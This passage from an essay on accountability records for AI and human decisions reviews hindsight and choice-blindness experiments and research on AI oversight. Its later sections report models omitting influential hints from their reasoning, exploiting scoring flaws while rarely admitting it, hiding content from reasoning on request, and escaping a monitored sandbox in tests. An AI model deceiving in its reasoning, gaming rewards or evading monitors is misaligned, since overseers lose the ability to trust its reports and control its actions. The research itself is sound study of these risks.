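An outside organization can also write the assessment itself, as METR did in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which assesses the danger from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR states that the redactions left out nothing important to its conclusions, except where the report says otherwise. An outside author has less reason to start from the conclusion that a model is safe, but it depends on the companies for access, and a company can decline to take part.

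Some doubts come from inside the companies. According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and accused the laboratories of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads the Anthropic team that reviewed the pilot internally, stayed, but put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. Neither statement shows that any particular report was wrong, and Hubinger's forecast could be right even if today's models pose little risk. To judge the reports, an outsider would need to know what objections staff raised before each release and what the company did about them.

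### A named owner and a recorded challenge

Rosenbacke and colleagues propose keeping exactly that information. They argue that organisations give away control of AI through one delegation after another, until nobody is in a position to refuse. Their remedy is a record, written before anyone acts on a decision, that shows:

- who supplied the evidence;
- who challenged the decision beforehand, and what they said;
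- who made it;
- whether anyone could still stop or reverse it;
- what happened afterwards.

The record would also cover decisions made before a release, such as which tests to run and which incidents to call minor, because those choices may already have settled whether the company releases the model. An independent supervisor would read every record in full. The public would see a summary naming the person responsible and anyone who overrode a warning. The name of the person who challenged the decision would stay confidential so that junior staff could object safely. If something later went wrong, reviewers would judge how the responsible person made the decision rather than its outcome, which should limit hindsight bias.

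AI agents need an extra entry, because an agent may keep following an instruction long after the person who gave it has moved to another job. Each agent would have a named owner, a one-line statement of purpose, only the permissions required for that purpose, and an expiry date. The agent would stop on that date unless someone renewed it, so the review trigger would work even if everyone had forgotten about the agent.

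Rosenbacke and colleagues also want each company to publish how long it took to build a model and how long independent reviewers took to check it. In the pilot, METR began its official review on 20 August 2025 and published it on 28 October, just under ten weeks later. In that time Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, which the argument did not cover. A longer review is not necessarily better, but comparing the times is useful because it shows that Anthropic was releasing models faster than outsiders could finish reviewing its argument about the previous one.

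Three of the four people who made the proposal disclose that they work on tools for reviewing decisions. Nobody has tested the full scheme at an AI company. The proposal cites fifty older practices as support, from football referees to bank supervision. These examples show that people have often found it useful to have someone who can say no, but because they were chosen to illustrate the point, they cannot show how often the practice works.

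Boeing's experience also suggests that naming an owner is not enough. The chief project engineer approved MCAS without knowing about the single sensor or the test pilot's slow response. Recording his name would have helped investigators know whom to ask, but it would not have given him the information he lacked. The written challenge is the more useful part of the proposal, if it reaches the decision-maker in time. Rosenbacke and colleagues warn that a company may hear an objection and record it only after the decision, when it can no longer change anything.

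Personal responsibility can also make people too protective of their reputations. Rosenbacke and colleagues mention surgeons who keep their death rates down by refusing very sick patients. An executive whose name will appear beside every overridden warning might approve whatever is easiest to defend, or discourage staff from putting warnings in writing. A company could watch for this by counting how many decisions changed after a challenge. If written challenges nearly stopped while releases continued, the supervisor should ask staff in private whether they really have no objections.

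## Experiments on whether stated reasons are real and whether recording them helps

Asking staff in private may bring out objections that they never wrote down, but people can also be sincerely wrong about their own reasons. A reader can seldom tell from a record alone whether it gives the real reasons, which is called its fidelity. Experimenters can test fidelity because they control what people know and what influences them, so they can compare the explanation with what actually happened.

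### How knowing the outcome changes a judgement

The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff (1975), in *Hindsight ≠ Foresight*, gave students a short account of the war that began in 1814 between Britain and the Gurkhas of Nepal, along with four possible outcomes. One group read nothing about the actual outcome, while four other groups each read that a different outcome had happened. Everyone then estimated how likely each outcome had been, given the facts in the account.

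| Ending | Average estimate without knowing the result | Average estimate by those told it had happened |
|---|---|---|
| British victory | 34% | 57% |
| Gurkha victory | 21% | 38% |
| Stalemate without a peace settlement | 32% | 48% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12% | 27% |

People rated each ending 15 to 23 percentage points more likely if they believed it had happened, although three of the four groups believed something false. In a second experiment, Fischhoff asked people to answer as they would have without knowing the result, but they could not ignore it.

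In *I Knew It Would Happen*, Fischhoff and Beyth (1975) tested people's memory of their own forecasts. Before President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, students estimated the chances of various events on the trips. Afterwards they tried to recall those estimates. For events they believed had happened, they tended to remember giving higher chances than they had. The researchers could detect this only because they had kept the original answers, which supports writing forecasts down.

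Guilbault and colleagues (2004) combined 95 studies of hindsight bias and found a moderate average effect, with a *d* of 0.39. This statistic is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual scores vary. At that size, a typical person who knows the outcome gives it a higher probability than about 65% of people who don't.

The effect on professional reviewers can be larger. Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991), in *Effect of Outcome on Physician Judgments of Appropriateness of Care*, asked 112 anaesthetists to judge the care in 21 cases that had ended badly. Each case had two versions, identical except that the patient's injury was temporary in one and permanent in the other. Changing the injury from temporary to permanent lowered the share of reviewers who called the care appropriate by 31 percentage points. The anaesthetists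 read summaries and did not discuss them with colleagues, but judging a doctor's care from a case history is close to what doctors do at a morbidity and mortality conference.

### Reasons for choices people did not make

People can also give reasons for a decision they never made. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task*, showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to point to the face they found more attractive in each pair. In some rounds, the experimenter then handed them the photograph they had chosen and asked why they had chosen it. In three rounds, the experimenter used a conjuring trick to hand them the rejected photograph instead.

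Participants detected only about a quarter of the swaps, even counting people who said later that they had suspected something. For the other swaps, they explained why they preferred a face they had just turned down. One participant said they liked the woman's earrings, though the woman they had picked wore none. On average, these explanations were about as specific and confident as those for real choices, so a reader could not have used either quality to tell them apart. The researchers call this effect *choice blindness*.

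The same research group repeated the test outside the laboratory. At a supermarket, 180 shoppers tasted pairs of jams or smelled pairs of teas, and noticed fewer than a third of the swaps. In a 2012 study, 160 people filled in a survey of their moral opinions, and a trick with the paper reversed the meaning of two statements they had answered. When they discussed their answers, 69% accepted at least one of the reversed statements as their own view, and many argued for it.

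These studies show that a fluent, sincere explanation can be false. Most of the choices were trivial and the participants had no reason to expect a trick, so the results don't establish how often this happens when a committee spends a month on a decision and attaches its evidence. Still, an organisation should not treat good writing as a sign that the stated reasons are the real ones. Checking a stated reason against something outside the record works better, as it did when a pharmacist looked for the blood tests that doctors had promised to order.

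### Writing reasons down as a guard against hindsight

*Eliminating the Hindsight Bias* (Arkes, Faust and colleagues, 1988) tested a simple remedy on 194 neuropsychologists. All read a patient's history and considered three diagnoses. Some estimated the probability of each diagnosis without knowing the answer. The others were told that one diagnosis was correct, then stated what probability they would have given it beforehand. About half of this second group also had to write one reason why each diagnosis might be right.

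Of the people who wrote no reasons, 58% showed hindsight bias, compared with 41% of those who wrote reasons. If listing reasons had no effect, chance would produce a gap this large about 4% of the time, so this single experiment is encouraging but not conclusive.

The neuropsychologists wrote their reasons after they had learned the answer, so the experiment supports an exercise for reviewers but did not test a decision record. Before the discussion starts at a case conference, everyone could take two minutes to write down one point in favour of each diagnosis the doctor might have considered.

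Asking for many alternatives may do harm. In *When Debiasing Backfires*, Sanna, Schwarz and Stocker (2002) returned to the war with the Gurkhas and asked people to think of either two or ten ways it could have ended differently. Those asked for ten showed more hindsight bias, probably because they struggled to think of that many and took the difficulty as a sign that the real outcome had been inevitable. A form that requires many alternatives could therefore make a past decision look more obvious than it was.

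### Answering for the reasoning or for the result

Some experiments come closer to testing a duty to give reasons, because the participants knew in advance that they would have to justify themselves. In *Accountability and the Perseverance of First Impressions*, Tetlock (1983) had people read the evidence in a murder case, with the incriminating parts either first or last. People who did not expect to justify their verdict gave too much weight to whatever they read first, but those who knew from the start that they would have to justify it did not. Telling people only after they had read the evidence made little difference, because they had already formed an impression and could only defend it.

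American courts already hold agencies to the reasons they gave when they made a decision. Tetlock's experiment suggests that requiring reasons early can also improve the decision itself, because the people making it expect to have to give them.

In a 1999 review, Lerner and Tetlock concluded that accountability encourages careful thinking mainly when people do not know what their audience wants to hear. People who do know tend to move towards their audience's view. For example, a junior analyst whose chief executive plainly wants to launch a product may write a well-argued case for launching it.

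Laboratory studies had mostly suggested judging people by how they reason, because people held accountable only for results may become anxious or stick with a failing plan. *Accountability and Adaptive Performance Under Uncertainty* (2017) complicated this advice with a much longer experiment. Chang, Atanasov and colleagues randomly assigned more than a thousand volunteers in a forecasting tournament to be held accountable for their reasoning, their accuracy, both or neither. The volunteers predicted world events for ten months.

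| What forecasters answered for | Main finding |
|---|---|
| Neither | Less accurate than the accountable forecasters |
| Their reasoning | More accurate than with no accountability, and their explanations helped other people to forecast better |
| Their accuracy | More accurate than those who answered for reasoning, by a margin that grew over time |
| Both | More accurate than with reasoning alone, and better at sharing knowledge than with accuracy alone |

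The most relevant finding for decision records is that writing good explanations passed on knowledge to other people that an accuracy score could not, although it was not the best way to improve the writers' own forecasts. A case library also depends on passing on knowledge in this way.

The result probably applies best to decisions that resemble the tournament's questions, such as whether a customer will repay a loan within a year. The forecasters received clear answers within months and could adjust. A committee that approves one medical AI system may wait years for a clear result, and luck may determine much of it. Rosenbacke and colleagues' proposal to judge a responsible executive by the process makes sense in that situation, but ignoring results that arrive quickly and often would waste information.

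### What debriefing experiments measured

In a debriefing, people who have just finished a task discuss what happened, why it happened and what they will do next time. Two *meta-analyses*, which combine the results of many studies, found substantial benefits. *Do Team and Individual Debriefs Enhance Performance?* (Tannenbaum and Cerasoli, 2013) combined 46 samples with 2,136 participants and found an average *d* of 0.67, which means that a typical team that debriefs does better than about 75% of teams that don't. *A Meta-Analysis of the Effectiveness of the After-Action Review* (Keiser and Arthur, 2021) combined 61 studies and found an average *d* of 0.79.

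Which events people discuss also matters. In *After-Event Reviews* (Ellis and Davidi, 2005), Israeli soldiers learning to navigate improved more if they reviewed both their successes and their failures than if they reviewed only their failures. This gives some support to the Leiden surgeons' practice of discussing every patient, not only those who came to harm.

Neither average predicts what a yearly review of AI decisions would achieve. In many of the studies, the same people repeated a similar task soon after the discussion, often in training or a simulator, so they remembered what they had done and could soon apply the lesson. An organisation reviewing a two-year-old purchase may have neither advantage. At the surgical conferences where the same lessons kept recurring, staff turnover was blamed. Studies with disappointing results are also less likely to be published, which may inflate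 the averages. The meta-analyses are good evidence for discussing work soon after it is done, but they do not isolate the effect of keeping a written record.

### Why a model's written reasoning can leave out its reasons

An AI model's reasoning text, also called its *chain of thought*, can be incomplete, although it looks like a record made at the time of the decision, which reviewers of human decisions often lack. The model calculates each word from everything in the conversation so far, so a detail in the question can affect the answer without appearing in the reasoning. Training usually rewards the right answer, whether or not the reasoning mentions everything that led to it.

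*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) measured how often models' stated reasoning left out something that had influenced their answers. The researchers gave models multiple-choice questions twice, once plainly and once with a hint that pointed to a particular answer. The hints included a remark that a Stanford professor favoured the answer and an answer key hidden in the question's formatting. If a model switched to the suggested answer, the hint was probably the cause, so the researchers checked whether the chain of thought mentioned using it. They also corrected for switches that would have happened by chance.

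| When a hint changed the answer, how often the reasoning mentioned it | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | DeepSeek R1 |
|---|---|---|
| All six kinds of hint | 25% | 39% |
| Hints whose use would be a concern, such as a leaked answer | 20% | 29% |

Chains of thought that left out the hint were longer on average than those that mentioned it, so lack of space does not explain the omissions. Further training on difficult problems, with rewards for correct answers, made Claude's reasoning more faithful at first, but faithfulness then levelled off at 28% on one set of questions and 20% on a harder set.

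In another experiment, the researchers trained a model in six artificial settings where a flaw in the scoring rewarded wrong answers. The model learned to exploit the flaw more than 99% of the time. In five of the six settings, it mentioned doing so in fewer than 2% of cases.

An organisation that saved these chains of thought as its statement of reasons would usually have kept a plausible but incomplete account. The hints were simple enough for a model to follow without any working, so it did not need to mention them. In August 2025, METR repeated the test with hints so complicated that a model had to work through them before using them, and the models' reasoning then nearly always revealed the hint. On this evidence, a chain of thought is most informative when the model cannot do the task without it.

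### Reasoning that is becoming less visible

Models can now do much more without writing out their reasoning. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang and colleagues, OpenAI, 2026) examined models' ability to solve problems with no written reasoning and to control, when asked, what their reasoning text contains. Either ability could make written reasoning less informative.

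The first ability, unwritten reasoning, was greater in models with lower *perplexity*, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next piece of text after its initial training, before developers refine it. Some changes to a model's internal design also increased this ability. Reinforcement learning and training on text produced by other models could increase the second ability. OpenAI acknowledges that neither ability directly measures whether a monitor would catch misbehaviour, but it still expects models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent.

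The loss of monitorability found with lower perplexity is hard for developers to avoid, because better prediction is a basic goal of training. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) collects further evidence of the link and asks every leading laboratory to publish how perplexity and monitorability change together in its own models.

OpenAI had been more optimistic in March 2026, when it reported as good news that models were surprisingly poor at controlling their reasoning text. It also reported that this control declined with further training after the initial stage. By November it had found that reinforcement learning, which is part of that further training, can increase that control. An organisation that relied on the March result in a risk argument would have had to reopen it after eight months.

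The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found a similar trend. Its researchers Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, report that many of the properties that make AI agents possible to oversee are weakening, some faster than they had expected. A Chinese news report on the study, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), gives several of the figures:

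- Without writing any working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for models tested earlier was about six minutes.
- Recent models were better than older ones at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, but they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words.
- Researchers told models to try to leave a simulated *sandbox*, a closed environment that limits what a program can reach. A monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of the attempts that Claude Mythos 5.2 actually made succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models.

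The last figure, 45%, excludes the 64% of test runs in which the model refused. The researchers also used a pre-release version with its safeguards off, and the monitor caught nearly all of the escapes that required the most complicated actions. The tests of hidden content likewise involved explicit instructions, so they do not measure how often models leave things out in ordinary use.

The monitor that saw only actions is the closest comparison to a later reviewer, because it had roughly the information a log provides. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* explains that reading a model's reasoning can be far more effective than watching its actions and outputs alone. If the reasoning becomes less informative, an investigator will increasingly have to work from the log. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) defines oversight to include understanding,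 after an incident, what happened, so the problem affects later review as well as efforts to stop harm as it happens.

Developers may be able to reverse part of the decline. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe an extra training stage that rewards reasoning for being informative about the model's own answer, not for satisfying a monitor. Other researchers' techniques had made the reasoning of three models less informative, and the extra stage improved monitoring for all three. It also helped with models without this damage.

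That result is promising, but reasoning can predict an answer without causing it. The people in the face experiment gave explanations that matched the photograph they were holding. A hospital or bank using such a model would still want to test whether changing the stated reason changed the answer.

### VERDICT: deriving the decision from its stated reasons

A different approach is to take the final decision away from the language model. *Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (2026) describes VERDICT, a system that decides whether a patient qualifies for a clinical trial. A language model translates the trial's requirements and the patient's notes into precise logical statements. A *solver*, a program that checks whether a set of such statements can all be true together, then makes the decision, and the explanation comes from the solver's working.

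VERDICT labels every fact as established by the patient's notes, set by a written policy's default where the notes lack the information, or unknown. The solver gives unknown facts whatever values would help the patient qualify and lists them as assumptions. It then looks for the smallest set of changes that would reverse the decision, which the developers call *pivotal conditions*.

Suppose an invented trial admits adults with a kidney score of at least 45 who either do not take warfarin or have a clotting score of 2.5 or less:

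$$\text{age}\ge 18 \;\text{ and }\; \text{kidney}\ge 45 \;\text{ and }\; (\text{no warfarin} \;\text{ or }\; \text{clotting}\le 2.5)$$

A 62-year-old patient takes warfarin, has a kidney score of 38 and has no clotting score on file. The solver finds the patient ineligible because of the kidney score. It reports that a kidney score of 45 would reverse the decision, assuming the clotting score is no higher than 2.5. A language model might also have given the warfarin as a reason, but stopping the warfarin would not make this patient eligible.

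The assumptions and pivotal conditions answer Brandes's question about what must stay true. They would also make good triggers for reviewing a decision. If a patient qualified because of a kidney score of 50, for example, the hospital could reopen the decision automatically when a later test fell below 45.

The developers compared VERDICT with systems in which a language model makes the whole decision. On 552 pairs of patients and trials, using GPT-4.1, VERDICT agreed with the reference answers 90.2% of the time and the best rival 87.9%. That lead is small enough to be due to chance, but it shows that the formal method did not reduce accuracy. VERDICT was also more consistent. Even when the researchers applied the policy on missing facts to each requirement in advance, the rival systems' final decisions followed it in only 71% to 81% of cases. VERDICT's solver applies the policy the same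 way every time if the language model has labelled the facts correctly.

One clinician compared the explanations without knowing which system had written them. The clinician preferred VERDICT's in 13 of 16 comparisons with one rival and never preferred that rival's. In 16 comparisons with another rival, the clinician preferred VERDICT's in 11 and the rival's in three. In one case, a rival system rejected a 10-year-old boy with symptoms of sleep apnoea because the trial did not explicitly accept children. VERDICT found no rule excluding children and accepted him, listing the facts that staff should confirm in person.

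The most relevant test of fidelity works like the hint experiments in reverse. The researchers took patients whom a system had rejected, edited their notes to remove the stated obstacles, and ran the system again. If the stated reasons were the real ones, the patients should now qualify.

| | VERDICT | Best rival on this test |
|---|---|---|
| Decision changed, among altered notes that an AI checker accepted | 84.3% | 65.0% |
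| Altered notes a clinician reviewed | 15 | 18 |
| Of those, how many the clinician found valid | 7 | 15 |
| Estimated rate after correcting for the clinician's findings | 80.9% | 72.7% |
| Range of uncertainty (95%) | 56% to 95% | 65% to 82% |

The reported 19-point gap is therefore much less certain than it looks. The clinician rejected more than half of VERDICT's altered notes in the sample, and after the correction the two ranges overlap almost completely. The test also covered only changes from ineligible to eligible. A stronger argument for VERDICT, which does not depend on these figures, is that once the facts are in logical form, changing the pivotal conditions must change the decision, because the solver calculates the decision from those conditions.

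That guarantee applies only after the language model's translation. If the model misreads a laboratory result, the solver will reason correctly from a false fact. The developers examined all 59 cases in which VERDICT disagreed with the official answers on a second set of 363 pairs. Translation errors caused ten of these disagreements, while different assumptions about missing information caused 31. VERDICT had listed its assumptions, so a doctor could object to them.

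People can also read too much into the word "eligible." VERDICT labeled a 65-year-old man eligible for a trial on blood clots in the lung when his notes confirmed his age but not the clot, and it left 12 items for staff to check. That is reasonable if the hospital is deciding whom to invite for screening, but it would be reckless to treat the label as permission to start treatment.

The patients were synthetic, the models are well behind current ones, and five GPT-5 judges supplied the reference answers for the first 552 pairs. The method also needs rules that someone can state precisely, such as the written entry requirements for clinical trials and many welfare benefits. OpenAI had no such rule for weighing pleased users against uneasy testers, so a solver could have worked out what followed from a chosen threshold but not which threshold was right.

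### What happens when organisations start keeping records

Experiments on individuals and models leave out colleagues, deadlines and bosses. In *Accountability Capture*, Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues (2025) asked 100 people who build, manage or use algorithmic systems how record-keeping had affected their workplaces. The researchers recruited respondents in 21 countries through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Most respondents had no more than five years' experience.

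Most respondents (87%) said their organisation already recorded information about its system automatically. Fifty-eight said keeping records had changed their organisation, and 50 of those called the changes positive. They mentioned better compliance, efficiency and staff wellbeing, and one said colleagues had become more serious about documenting what was relevant.

But 23 respondents said that employees had tried to resist or evade the record-keeping, which does not necessarily mean they falsified records. One respondent blamed a lack of technical skill, and another said resistance had been a much bigger problem at the beginning. In the most serious account, which Brandes cites, staff altered records for an audit and then changed them back. A system that keeps every earlier version would expose such changes if the auditor checked the history as well as the current entry.

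Those staff had altered the information to fit their performance targets, which suggests a motive. In the survey, 47% said their organisation used records to monitor or improve staff performance, and some respondents described staff becoming depressed or less focused under an "Orwellian feeling" of surveillance. Employees who expect an admission of doubt to count against them have good reason to leave it out. NASA's managers had given auditors a similar explanation for not submitting their mistakes.

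Chappidi and colleagues did not choose their respondents to represent any industry, so the percentages are not estimates for organisations in general. The survey also relied on people's impressions, which may be too favourable among those who helped introduce the records and too harsh among those who resented them. Nobody compared the quality of decisions before and after the records were introduced. In a stronger test, an organisation would introduce decision records in some randomly chosen teams first, then compare how often and how soon each group's later reviews found a failed assumption. The test should also check whether managers used the records to assess individual staff, since that could change what people were willing to write.
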